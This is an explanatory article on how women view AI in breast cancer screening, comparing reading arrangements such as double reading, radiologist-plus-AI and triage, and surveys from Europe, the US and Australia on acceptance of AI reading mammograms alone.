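# What women want from AI in mammography screening: human oversight and the radiologist-plus-AI reading model

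## Who reads a screening mammogram, and where can AI fit in?

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. The X-ray image is called a mammogram. In most programmes, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, looks at each mammogram and decides whether it shows anything suspicious. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now make the same judgement, and some health services have begun to use it. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) mention its use in clinics in the United States and Hungary and in the screening programme of the Danish capital region in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

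In mammography screening, AI may flag findings for a radiologist, replace one, choose which mammograms radiologists read, or make decisions without a radiologist. Women's opinions differ a good deal between these uses, so it helps to understand the uses, and the routine they would change, first.

### From the X-ray to the result

Most organised programmes invite women by age. The UK programme invites those aged 50 to 71 every three years, and more than two million attend annually, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in Ghana's New Statesman. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and Australia invites women aged 50 to 74. Staff take X-rays of each breast, usually from two angles, and the woman goes home. Her images go to a reader, a person qualified to judge screening mammograms. The reader is usually a radiologist, but in the UK is sometimes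 a radiographer, who is trained mainly to take the images.

The reader either clears the mammogram or marks it as suspicious. A suspicious mammogram can lead to recall, in which the programme calls the woman back for tests such as further X-rays, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram (single reading), sometimes with the help of older detection software. Most European programmes, and Australia's, use double reading, in which two readers judge every mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a consensus meeting. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading for organised programmes, based on evidence of moderate certainty.

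In BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report that in 2024 the meetings discussed 7.2% of examinations, while the programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%. More than half of the cases discussed therefore did not lead to a recall. The second reader raises the chance of spotting a cancer, and the consensus meeting limits the number of extra recalls.

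Few women know how their mammograms are read. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians of screening age whether they knew that two radiologists review each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Only 21% did, and another 11% knew part of it.

### What screening finds and what it misses

Pearce and colleagues put that question in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options with different features, so that researchers can calculate how much each feature influences their choices. They also gave participants figures on Australian screening. Of every 10,000 women screened, the programme recalls about 500, and about 60 of those have breast cancer. Among women with a clear result, another eight or nine per 10,000 learn within two years that they have the disease.

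Those eight or nine are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram. Others are aggressive cancers that grew quickly afterwards, and no reader could have found them.

The usual measures of performance can be calculated from these numbers. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 6. The recall rate is the share of women called back, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the test detects. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, it is 60 out of 68 or 69, or about 88%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled. About 9,930 of the 10,000 women have no cancer, and about 440 of them are recalled, so specificity is about 96%.

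Because cancer is rare among the women screened, a one-point change in specificity affects far more women than a one-point change in sensitivity. For every 10,000 women screened, one point of specificity changes whether about 99 women without cancer are recalled. One point of sensitivity changes whether cancer is detected in less than one woman per 10,000, but that difference may matter enormously to a woman who has cancer.

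The measures also become available at different times. A programme can count recalls and detected cancers within months, but it can calculate sensitivity only after interval cancers have had time to appear. In GEMINI, a prospective evaluation of AI in the Grampian region of Scotland, De Vries and colleagues state that they could not assess the actual sensitivity of either the radiologists or the AI because the three-year follow-up had not finished. A higher detection rate is encouraging in the meantime, but it does not show how many cancers both the radiologists and the AI missed.

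### Why programmes want AI

The most pressing reason to use AI is a shortage of readers. Yao and Chae (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that screening volumes rise as programmes widen their age ranges, breast radiologists are scarce in many regions, and double reading doubles the labour on examinations that are overwhelmingly normal. The other reason is missed cancers. In *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, Milch and Lee (2025) put better detection first among the aims of AI in reading mammograms, followed by fewer recalls and smoother work.

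These aims can call for different arrangements. Replacing a radiologist with AI saves labour, while adding AI to the existing radiologists is a way to find more cancers but saves little or no labour. The UK's EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, tests the first option, with AI replacing one of the two human readers. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for UK radiologists, welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

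### The jobs AI can do

Screening AI typically gives each examination a score for how likely it is to show cancer. A threshold for that score, and the rules around it, determine what happens next. Lowering the threshold makes the AI flag more women, so it catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In GEMINI, the researchers could choose among four thresholds that the manufacturer had set in advance.

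*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts 13 studies, covering about a million examinations, by the AI's role in reading. In the most limited role, AI support, radiologists read every mammogram and can see the AI's marks or score, but the AI's result does not count as a separate reading. A hospital programme in Córdoba, Spain, gave this support to both radiologists in double reading, and three US centres gave it to the one radiologist who reads each mammogram there. The European guideline panel suggests double reading with AI support, but suggests that programmes should not replace double reading with a single reader who has AI support. The evidence for both suggestions is very uncertain.

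In the radiologist-plus-AI model, one radiologist and the AI each judge the mammogram. If both find it clear, the woman gets a clear result without a second person looking at it. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. This was the most common design among the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. In the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations (*ESR Essentials*), Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) see potential for AI to replace one of two readers "at least partly".

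The details of the rule for handling disagreement between the radiologist and the AI matter. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a large retrospective study, used the AI as the second reader only where it agreed with the first human reader. Every other case went to a second human, as in ordinary double reading. The study also tested a more cautious version, in which the AI's reading counted only when both it and the first reader found the mammogram clear. By contrast, Sossavi and colleagues describe two studies that simulated a rule with no arbitration, under which a woman would be recalled if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her mammogram. The AI could then cause a woman to be recalled even though the only person who looked at her images thought they were clear.

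In triage, AI sorts mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, which determines how many people look at each one. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and every examination still had a human reader. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that Italian medical societies favour the same principle, using AI to determine which mammograms get one radiologist and which get two.

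Other researchers have tested triage in which the AI alone clears the lowest-risk women and radiologists read the rest. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected, this removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading. In some designs, the AI also recalls the highest-risk women automatically, so radiologists read only the middle group.

It is therefore hard to tell from the word "triage" whether a person will look at a given woman's images, and this affects how to read the surveys. In the choice experiment by Pearce and colleagues, triage meant that specialists examined images only from the half of women who were not at very low risk. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) held discussion groups with 40 Australian women in 2022 for *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, and also presented triage as a system in which radiologists do not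 read some mammograms. Women who objected to triage in either study were objecting to this kind of system, not to the Swedish version.

Under AI alone, also called standalone AI, the software decides whether to recall each woman, and no person looks at her images first. People still carry out the tests after a recall, so only women who are not recalled go without any human check. Sossavi and colleagues left this arrangement out of their pooled analysis because it has no direct counterpart in practice. Pearce and colleagues thought it was an unlikely policy but included it in their survey to capture the full range of women's preferences.

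### How many human readings each arrangement needs

When 10,000 women are screened and two radiologists each read every mammogram, they make 20,000 readings, not counting arbitration. The number is the same if they use AI as support. If one radiologist reads every mammogram alongside AI, it falls to 10,000. Triage also takes 10,000 human readings if the AI clears half the women and two radiologists read the other half's mammograms, but then no human sees the images of 5,000 women. AI alone requires no human readings.

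| Arrangement, for 10,000 women | Human readings | Women whose images no person reads before the result |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with or without AI support | 20,000 | 0 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 10,000 | 0 |
| Triage: one human reader for the lowest-risk 90%, two for the rest | 11,000 | 0 |
| Triage: no human reader for the lowest-risk 50%, two for the rest | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| AI alone | 0 | 10,000 |

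The 11,000 row approximates the Swedish design, assuming about a tenth of women receive the top score. It implies 45% fewer readings than with two radiologists, close to the 44% reduction measured in the trial. So a programme can save nearly as much reading by having one radiologist read most women's mammograms as by having none read half of them. Cutting readings by much more than half would leave some mammograms without a radiologist's reading.

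Arbitration eats into these savings. At the Norwegian rate, consensus meetings would discuss about 720 of the 10,000 cases, with two or three radiologists present. In GEMINI, where disagreements between the AI and the first radiologist went to a second one, the researchers calculated a 44% cut in workload for the leanest version. The figure was 37% for a version that relied on the AI only to confirm clear mammograms. (They call both versions "triage", though one radiologist reads every mammogram that the AI assesses.)

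Halving the number of readings would save less time than it might seem, because reading a screening mammogram is quick. The median in Norway was 25 seconds. Hovda and colleagues allowed a generous minute per reading and found that screen-reading for the whole country took 6.5 working years of radiologists' time in 2024, or 9% of the total work of radiologists at the breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut that to 4.5%. The rest of these radiologists' time goes on consensus meetings, recalled women and patients with symptoms. If the AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved. For a programme short of radiologists, the effect on recalls may matter as much as the number of readings.

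### What "second reader" means

Researchers and regulators use "second reader" in two nearly opposite senses. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance for makers of detection software, the term describes when the radiologist sees the software's marks. The radiologist first reads the images unaided, then immediately sees the marks and can look again before deciding. In concurrent reading, the alternative, the marks are available from the start. The same radiologist makes the decision in both cases. Under US single reading, a second-reader AI adds a check to the radiologist's own reading.

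In European double reading, two people read each mammogram in turn, as first and second reader. An AI "second reader" there usually replaces the second person, but some designs keep both radiologists and add the AI. GEMINI included one such design, which de Vries and colleagues call an "AI-Additional Read". Two radiologists read as usual, and if they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, human readers reviewed her images again. About 12% of the women had this extra review, which raised the workload by 6%.

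Which reader the AI replaces can also matter. In the Danish programme studied in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers were more experienced and more accurate than first readers. The researchers therefore expected screening to find fewer cancers when AI replaced the second reader than when it replaced the first. In other programmes, the first reader may simply be whoever opened the file first.

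Double-reading programs differ in whether the radiologists can see each other's verdicts. In Norway, the two radiologists judge independently. In the Swedish region that hosted MASAI, ordinary double reading is unblinded, as Schiaffino and colleagues note, so the second radiologist can know what the first one thought. Programs that use AI must also decide when radiologists see its result. The GEMINI researchers withheld the AI's result until the radiologists had made their final decision. A radiologist who sees it earlier may benefit from it, or may fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

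Women who agree to AI as a second reader may be agreeing to different things depending on where they live. At a US clinic, the AI is an extra check on the radiologist. In Norway or Scotland, it may well replace one of the people who would otherwise look at the mammogram.

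## How many women accept AI reading their mammogram alone?

Few women accept AI reading their mammogram alone when researchers ask about it directly. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who came for screening in Dallas in 2023. Only 23 were comfortable with AI alone, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *A small percentage of Women Trust AI Alone to Interpret Mammograms*. In a 2024 survey at a Dublin breast clinic, reported in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of patients disagreed with AI as the only reader.

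Elsewhere, the share of women in favour ranges from 0.5% to 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, which the table lists beside the answers. *Women's views on using artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Carter, Popic and colleagues, 2024) compares the recruitment, dates and main results of the Stockholm, English, Dutch, Milan and Norwegian surveys.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Question | Answer |
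|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 2018–19 | 2,196 women with a clear screening result | Computer only, if at least as good as the average physician, or two physicians? | 38% preferred computer only |
| East Midlands, England | 2019–20 | 4,096 women: hospital staff, their friends and relatives | Open comment on AI in breast screening | 47% positive, 36% mixed or undecided, 17% negative; no figure for AI alone |
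| Netherlands | 2020 | 922 women aged 16 to 75 from a population panel | Must a radiologist also look when a computer examines a mammogram? | 77.8% agreed |
| Grampian, Scotland | By 2021 | Women in the screening programme | Rating of a scenario in which AI replaces all human readers | Neutral on average |
| UK | By 2021 | 152 women, mostly aged 50 to 64 | Approve of AI-only reading, with abnormal mammograms going to a specialist? | 75% approved |
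| Milan | 2021 | 800 women waiting for screening | Should a radiologist always report the mammogram? | 94% agreed |
| Norway | 2022 | 8,355 women invited to screening | Which arrangement do you prefer? Would you be confident in a clear result from AI alone? | 0.5% preferred AI alone; 20.6% would be confident |
| Dallas | 2023 | 518 women attending screening | Comfortable with AI alone? | 4.4% were |
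| Dublin | 2024 | 1,534 patients at a clinic for breast symptoms | Agree to AI as the only reader? | 10.4% agreed, 66.9% disagreed |

### Wanting a human check

The Dutch survey has the best sample of the group. *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena, Yakar and colleagues, 2021) used a standing panel that represents the Dutch population, so its results depend less than most on who happened to be in a waiting room or was interested enough in AI to answer a letter.

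The women responded to five statements. The best-known result, 77.8%, is the share who agreed or strongly agreed that a radiologist needs to look too when a computer examines a mammogram. *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?*, by the journalist Erik Ridley, gives this wording, but other trade reports changed it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Most women reject AI as the only interpreter of their mammograms* reports that 78% answered no when asked whether they were comfortable with AI alone. Radiology Business' *78% of women oppose using AI to independently read mammograms* reports that the same women opposed it. Both versions are close to the statement the women agreed with but differ in meaning, because a woman can think a radiologist's check is necessary and still not know what she would do if her programme dropped it.

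The result also does not show that the other 22.2% accept AI alone, because some of them neither agreed nor disagreed. If nobody who considers a human check necessary would accept AI alone, at most about 22% of these women could have accepted it. With 922 respondents, random sampling error would move that figure by less than three percentage points in either direction.

By the same reasoning, at most 6% of the women in Milan would accept AI reading their mammogram alone, but the meaning of the survey answer is less certain there. Carter and colleagues report that 94% wanted radiologists always to be responsible for reporting. *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes the same 94% as wanting radiologists always to give their own interpretation. A radiologist could be responsible for a report that software had produced, so a woman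 might agree with the first statement and not the second.

The Dutch women were much less decided in their other answers. On AI as a second reader, 37.6% agreed and 37.1% neither agreed nor disagreed. Under Dutch double reading, an AI second reader would normally replace a radiologist. But the statement, as Ridley reports it, was about AI checking the radiologist's judgement, and a woman could easily have taken it to mean an extra check. Ongena and colleagues conclude that a radiologist as first reader with AI as second "finds most support at present". That is true of the options they tested, but fewer than four in ten women agreed with it.

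Fewer women wanted AI to select cases for a second reading than wanted it to replace the second radiologist. On selection, 41.7% were against, 31.5% in favour and 26.9% neutral. "Second reading" suggests that a radiologist has already read every mammogram. In that case, the lowest-risk women would get one human reader and the rest two, which is more human reading than if AI replaced the second radiologist. Perhaps women objected more to software deciding who deserves a closer look than to software checking a doctor. The survey doesn't show whether this was the reason, and some women may have imagined a system in which AI selected cases first and the lowest-risk group had no human reader.

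The last two statements were about who is responsible for the AI's errors. Many women took no side: 44.6% on whether the developer is responsible, and 39.2% on whether the radiologist is. Yet most of them were sure that a radiologist should look at the mammograms.

### How the choice of options changes the answer

People usually cite the Stockholm survey as evidence that women would accept AI alone. Jonmarker, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The future of breast cancer screening*, found that 839 women preferred a computer-only reading and 1,357 preferred two physicians. The question specified a computer at least as good as the average physician, which removed one of the main reasons to refuse.

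Even on those terms, 62% chose the physicians. When the women rated their confidence in different arrangements, they rated a computer reading followed by a physician's highest. Jonmarker and colleagues conclude that trust in computerised decisions was high, which is fair compared with near-total rejection, but it would be wrong to say that Stockholm women wanted radiologists out of the process.

*Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* (2025), a study of women who use the screening service in Victoria, Australia, contrasts strong Swedish support for autonomous AI with lower support in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy. It suggests that culture may play a part, but findings from Norway, Sweden's neighbour, make this explanation less convincing. In 2022, Holen, Martiniussen and colleagues surveyed women invited to the Norwegian screening programme, and only 0.5% preferred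 AI alone (*Women's attitudes and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2024).

A simpler explanation is that the Norwegian women had a third option, a radiologist together with AI, and 59% chose it. The Stockholm women had to choose between a computer and two physicians, even if they wanted both. Some of the 38% who chose the computer probably did so because they liked the idea of AI and had no other way to show it, but how many is unknown.

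In the Norwegian survey, 20.6% of the 8,355 respondents (roughly 1,700 women) said they would be confident in a clear result from AI alone, while 0.5% (about 40) preferred that arrangement. The 20.6% is closer to the share who would be at ease if the programme adopted AI alone and sent them its result, since the 0.5% counts only women for whom it is the first choice.

Acceptance can be much higher when women approve or reject each arrangement separately. AuntMinnieEurope's *Most women support AI use in breast screening, U.K. survey finds* (2021) describes a survey of 152 women who considered four scenarios. Of these women, 84% accepted AI support for two radiologists, 83% accepted the radiologist-plus-AI model, and 75% accepted AI-only reading with abnormal mammograms going to a specialist.

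If 128 of the 152 women favoured the first scenario and 114 approved of AI-only reading, at least 90 must have favoured both. Women could approve of AI-only reading without giving anything up. The mention of a specialist may also have raised approval, because it suggests that a person is involved. But if the AI missed a woman's cancer, she would still get a clear result without anyone having looked at her mammogram. Most Dutch women considered this unacceptable, if their answer about a human check is taken at face value.

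De Vries and colleagues, from the group that later ran GEMINI, also used scenarios in their Grampian survey. They asked screening participants to rate several possible uses of AI, and the average rating for replacing all human readers was neutral. That average could come from many women who did not mind either way or from two similarly sized groups with strong, opposing opinions, and a programme would face very different problems in each case.

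### Women who have not made up their minds

Neutral answers are common in these surveys, but headlines tend to omit them. In the English survey, the clearest example, 3,987 women wrote a comment about AI in breast screening. Of these, 1,880 were positive, 675 were negative and 1,432 had mixed feelings or no settled view. The organisers approached staff at four hospital trusts in the East Midlands between December 2019 and February 2020, and the staff could pass the survey on to friends and relatives.

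Support is 47% among all the women and 74% if the undecided are excluded. The comments covered AI in breast screening generally, and the researchers were mainly interested in AI replacing one of the two human readers, so a positive comment cannot be counted as support for AI reading mammograms alone.

Many of the English women had very little information. Only 27% of those aged 50 or over, and 22% of younger women, knew that two people read every mammogram in the national programme. The most common response about the benefits of AI was uncertainty about what they would be (543 women). Yet 847 of the 4,096, about a fifth, wrote that AI in breast screening would and should happen. Some of them may have welcomed AI without a clear idea of what it would replace.

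In the Dutch survey, undecided women could determine whether a majority accepted AI as a second reader, because they and the women who agreed made up three-quarters of the sample. In Dublin, they were too few to create a majority for AI as the only reader, since 10.4% of women agreed, 66.9% disagreed and about 23% did neither. Even if all the undecided women came to accept it, acceptance would reach only 33%, so a majority would also require some women who disagreed to change their minds.

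### Who answered

The second weakness of the Stockholm figure is serious because only 1.3% of the women invited to the survey replied. The invitation went to 164,444 women in the letter that gave them their final screening result. The 839 who preferred a computer were about 0.5% of everyone invited, and the views of the 98.7% who didn't reply are unknown. Women with more education were more likely to favour the computer, so if they were also more likely to reply, the survey overstates support. All the women had also just received a clear result, which may have made them more open to new ways of reading mammograms.

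Norway's response rate was higher but still low, at 9.9% of 84,543 invitations. The large number of respondents reduces random error in the percentages, but it does not correct for bias if women who reply to a survey on AI differ from those who ignore it.

The English sample was also large, but 93% of the women were in paid employment, and the survey had started among hospital staff. Hospital workers may know more than most people about staff shortages, and they may also have a stake in whether machines take over hospital jobs, so their answers could lean for or against AI.

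Surveys in waiting rooms and clinics reach women whom a letter or web link might miss, but they leave out women who do not attend. The Milan women filled in their questionnaires while waiting for the service they were judging. The Dublin patients were attending a clinic for people with breast symptoms rather than routine screening. A woman who has found a lump has a particular reason to want a doctor's opinion, and she is more likely to have cancer than a woman who feels well.

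The Dutch panel avoids most of these problems, but it included women from the age of 16, while the national programme invites women from 50 to 75. Many respondents were therefore giving an opinion about an examination they had never had. Including younger women is reasonable in a survey of public opinion, and programmes will invite them in the coming decades, but the results do not specifically represent current screening participants.

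Even when surveys use the same wording, women in different places can be considering different losses. In Dallas, AI alone would usually replace the only human reader, while in Norway it would replace two readers and the consensus meeting. Carter and colleagues also point out that researchers gave women information about the AI in only a minority of these studies, and argue that without such information a survey can capture only people's views of the AI they imagine.

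### Serbian women who wanted only doctors

In most of these places, many women who would refuse AI alone were open to AI helping a radiologist. A small study in Serbia found more resistance. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) reports on two group discussions held in Belgrade and Novi Sad in August 2024 with 17 women aged 50 to 69. Most would not trust an AI's reading and said they trusted only physicians. A few thought a physician and AI could both read a mammogram if the physician supervised and had the final say.

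This study is qualitative, so it cannot supply a percentage for the table. A research agency chose the women for variety. About half had had a mammogram, and the study excluded anyone who had had breast cancer. "Most" of the 17 women could mean as few as nine. Group discussion can also sway people towards the view of the first confident speaker, though the moderator tried to keep participation balanced. Unlike tick-box answers, the discussions can show how women arrive at a flat refusal.

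One reason is that these women placed great weight on the individual doctor. Ideally, they would choose the radiologist who read their mammogram, which they associated with private care. One woman who favoured a mix of doctor and AI still wanted to know the radiologist's background and who had corrected the AI. When AI reads a mammogram alone, women who judge a reading by the radiologist lose their main way of judging it.

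The women also had more immediate complaints about appointments that were hard to get and equipment that kept breaking down. One said AI was "top notch" in a country that had not yet reached the "elementary level". Some of the resistance was therefore to making AI a priority. The women were a long way from accepting AI in diagnosis now, but they did not refuse it on principle. Most thought that people in Serbia would come to support it if the results were visible and it earned their trust, as had happened with earlier innovations.

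Radiologists in the same study were more favourable towards AI. They could imagine it replacing one of the two readers under human supervision, and one described it as "just another reader in a row". They too would put their own opinion ahead of the AI's. One radiologist from a small town said her hospital had too few radiologists for double reading, so only one person read each mammogram there, although the national programme calls for two. Some Serbian women may therefore already have their mammograms read by fewer people than they think.

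### Which figures can be compared?

The safest comparisons are between answers from the same women in the same survey. In Dublin, 61% agreed to a radiologist and AI reading their mammogram, and 10.4% agreed to AI alone. Because the same patients answered both questions at the same clinic and time, the gap must come mostly from whether a radiologist was involved. The gap was in the same direction in Norway and in the small UK survey, though it was much narrower in the UK survey.

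The Dallas and Dublin surveys are the most comparable. In both, women at a breast imaging department answered a question about AI as the only reader, and the surveys took place within about a year of each other. Still, the difference between 4.4% and 10.4% is not good evidence that Americans and the Irish differ, because being "comfortable" with something arguably requires more than agreeing to it, and only the Dallas women were there for screening.

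The results in the table's last column cannot be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. In the Dutch and Milan results, agreement means wanting a radiologist. These percentages can only give an upper limit on the share of women who would accept AI alone, and only if we assume that a woman who wants a radiologist would not accept it. The Stockholm and Norwegian results both show women's first choices, but from different sets of options. The English comments and the Grampian average do not give a share of women who accept AI alone.

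Despite those limits, the results suggest a rough range of one woman in 25 to one in five who would have accepted AI alone when asked. The figures were 4.4% in Dallas, 10.4% in Dublin, 20.6% on the Norwegian confidence question and at most about 22% in the Dutch survey, though the countries and kinds of sample differed. Results from Stockholm and the small UK survey were well above that range, but both came from questions that made AI alone easier to accept. The Stockholm question included a guarantee of performance and offered no mixed option, while the UK question mentioned a specialist in its description and did not require respondents to choose.

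### Has opinion moved since 2024?

The Dublin fieldwork ended on 4 October 2024, and no survey in the table has more recent data. Publication dates can make the data look newer than they are. The Serbian study came out in February 2026, 18 months after the women gave their answers.

*Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, published in May 2026, surveyed 120 patients and members of the public, about nine in ten of them women. Half accepted AI interpreting mammograms or ultrasound scans alongside clinicians, and 44.5% accepted AI-assisted triage, which could mean either one human reader or none for the lowest-risk group. Monash University's *AI and breast screening* summarises a recent Australian discrete choice experiment in which the most popular arrangement was again AI and a radiologist reading the mammogram together. Both results are in line with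 the older surveys, but neither measures acceptance of AI alone, and neither has a fieldwork date that places it in 2025 or 2026.

The dated surveys don't establish a trend. The figures were 38% in Stockholm in 2018–19, 0.5% in Norway in 2022, 4.4% in Dallas in 2023 and 10.4% in Dublin in 2024, but the country, sample and question differed each time. The changes in wording alone could account for most of the apparent fall and rise. Detecting a real shift would require asking a similar group of women the same question again. The Dutch statement about a human check would be a good candidate, since it was put to a representative panel and the 2020 answer was clear.

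## How do women rate a radiologist and AI reading together?

Women rate a radiologist and AI reading together far more highly than AI alone. In Grampian, Milan, Norway and Dallas, most of the women surveyed approved of some version of this arrangement or chose it as their favourite. In Dallas, the AI would be an extra check on the one radiologist who normally reads each mammogram, while in Grampian and Norway it would replace one of the two readers.

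| Survey | Fieldwork | Who replied | What the women did | Result for a radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grampian | October 2020 | 187 of 364 (51%) | Approved of or objected to each of four scenarios | Approval clearly outweighed objection |
| Milan | May–June 2021 | 870, of whom 800 completed the questionnaire | Took a side on several possible uses of AI | 77% favoured AI as second reader |
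| Norway | October–December 2022 | 8,355 of 84,543 (9.9%) | Chose a preferred arrangement | 59% chose one radiologist plus AI |
| Dallas | February–August 2023 | 518 of 3,495 (14.8%) | Chose a preferred role for AI | 71.0% chose AI as second reader |

The Grampian survey had the highest response rate but the fewest women. For *Screening participants’ attitudes to the introduction of artificial intelligence in breast screening*, de Vries, Morrissey and colleagues (2021) offered a paper questionnaire to consecutive women at the Grampian screening service, and about half returned it. In Milan, a radiology fellow offered questionnaires to women in the waiting room of a cancer centre, but it is unclear how many declined.

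The Dallas response rate is probably an underestimate, because some of the women who did not reply may never have noticed the survey. When no staff member was free to offer it, the only invitation was a sign in the waiting area. Ozcan and colleagues found that respondents were similar in age and ethnicity to the clinic's patients as a whole. The clinic was less typical, since it belongs to a university hospital where about 70% of patients have private insurance.

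### Heeding an alarm and wanting a check

The Dallas women were asked whether, if the AI reported something abnormal, they would want a radiologist to review the images before they booked further tests. They were also asked whether they would want the AI to review an abnormal finding reported by a radiologist.

Of the 359 women who answered both questions, 88.9% wanted a radiologist to review the AI's finding, while 51.3% wanted the AI to review the radiologist's. Ozcan and colleagues counted both "probably" and "definitely" as wanting a review. Because the same women answered both questions, at least 135 of them (38%) must have wanted a radiologist to check the AI but not wanted the AI to check a radiologist. At least 144 (40%) must have wanted both checks.

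The gap almost disappeared when the women considered what they would do if the radiologist and the AI disagreed. If only the radiologist saw something abnormal, 419 of 445 women (94.2%) would go for further tests. If only the AI did, 412 (92.6%) would, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So these women would act on an alarm from either the radiologist or the AI, but only a radiologist's check was close to a requirement for them. A woman can take an AI alarm seriously without trusting the AI very much, because further tests would take time and worry her, but ignoring the alarm could leave a cancer untreated. Her wish for a radiologist's review is better evidence of whose judgement she relies on. Doubts about accuracy cannot fully explain this wish, since 58% of the whole sample thought AI was at least as good as a radiologist at detecting breast cancer.

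The preference for a human check has limits. Those 412 women would go for tests even though a radiologist had found their mammogram clear, so they did not treat the radiologist's opinion as final. Under arbitration, if the AI flags a mammogram that the first radiologist cleared, another person may dismiss the alarm. The woman then gets a clear result, probably without learning of the disagreement. Most of the Dallas women said they would want the tests in that situation. But saying yes to tests is easy in a survey, and arbitration exists partly to spare women unnecessary tests.

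A programme that used AI alone could offer a radiologist's review of every recall at little cost. At the Australian rate of 500 recalls per 10,000 women, about 445 would ask for one if they answered as the Dallas women did. The other 9,500 women would still get their clear results from the AI alone. The Dallas questions about review covered only abnormal findings, so they do not show how many women would want a radiologist to check a clear result.

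About three in ten respondents did not answer both review questions, which makes the exact percentages less certain. Even if none of them wanted a radiologist's review, the 319 women who did want one would still be 62% of the sample.

### When AI replaces one of two readers

The 71% figure from Dallas is weak evidence that women would accept losing a human reader, because a woman can like the idea of an extra check without having to give up the human reader.

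The Grampian questionnaire first explained that two specialists examine each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. The Australian and English surveys showed that most women do not know how double reading works, so this explanation let the Grampian women see what each scenario would remove from the process.

| Scenario | What the women read about it | Rating by the 187 women |
|---|---|---|
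| AI support | Specialists continue to examine every mammogram and have access to an AI | One of the two most approved |
| One radiologist plus AI | One specialist and the AI examine the mammograms; another specialist decides if they disagree | One of the two most approved |
| Triage, with no human reader for the lowest-risk group | If the AI finds a scan very likely to be normal, the woman is not called back; a specialist also reviews unclear or abnormal scans | Approved, but by less |
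| AI alone | The AI examines the mammograms and decides on recall "without input from specialists" | Neutral on average |

For each scenario, the researchers set aside the neutral answers and tested whether more women approved than objected. Significantly more women approved in every scenario except AI alone.

The small UK survey of 152 women was probably an earlier count of the same data. It also came from the University of Aberdeen and used the same four scenarios with screening participants in north-east Scotland, so it is safer not to treat it as separate evidence. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in this count, only two more women approved of AI support than of one radiologist plus AI (84% against 83%). Approval seems to have fallen very little when AI replaced one of the two readers, provided that another specialist settled disagreements.

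The Norwegian survey was a harder test because women had to state a preference. Carter and colleagues report that 59% chose a radiologist and AI, nearly twice the 31% who chose two radiologists, which is the current practice.

That is the best evidence in these surveys that women may accept AI in place of a reader, and even prefer it. They seem to have expected better screening in return. Stempniak's *Most women view mammography AI positively but still want human readers involved* quotes the researchers as saying participants expected AI to improve cancer detection and efficiency. If one radiologist plus AI found fewer cancers than two radiologists, some of the 59% might change their minds.

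The low response rate also makes the result less certain. Among the women who replied, one radiologist plus AI led two radiologists by 28 percentage points, or about 2,340 women. More than 76,000 others did not reply, and if they preferred two radiologists by just over three points, the overall result would be a tie.

Carter and colleagues give no figure for two radiologists with AI support, so it is also unclear how many Norwegian women would have chosen that arrangement. It was one of the two most popular in Grampian. Some women who chose one radiologist plus AI may have wanted AI involved without wanting fewer radiologists.

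Norway has since begun to test the arrangement that most respondents preferred. The AIMS Norway trial compares AI working with one or two radiologists against independent reading by two radiologists (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *AIMS Norway*).

### Letting AI sort the mammograms

Triage was less popular than one radiologist plus AI in Grampian, but 75% of the 152 women counted still approved of it. The questionnaire's wording shows that this figure refers to triage. It can look like support for AI-only reading because the news report describes AI reading the mammograms and referring abnormal ones to a specialist. Most of the women (61.2%) did not approve of AI alone.

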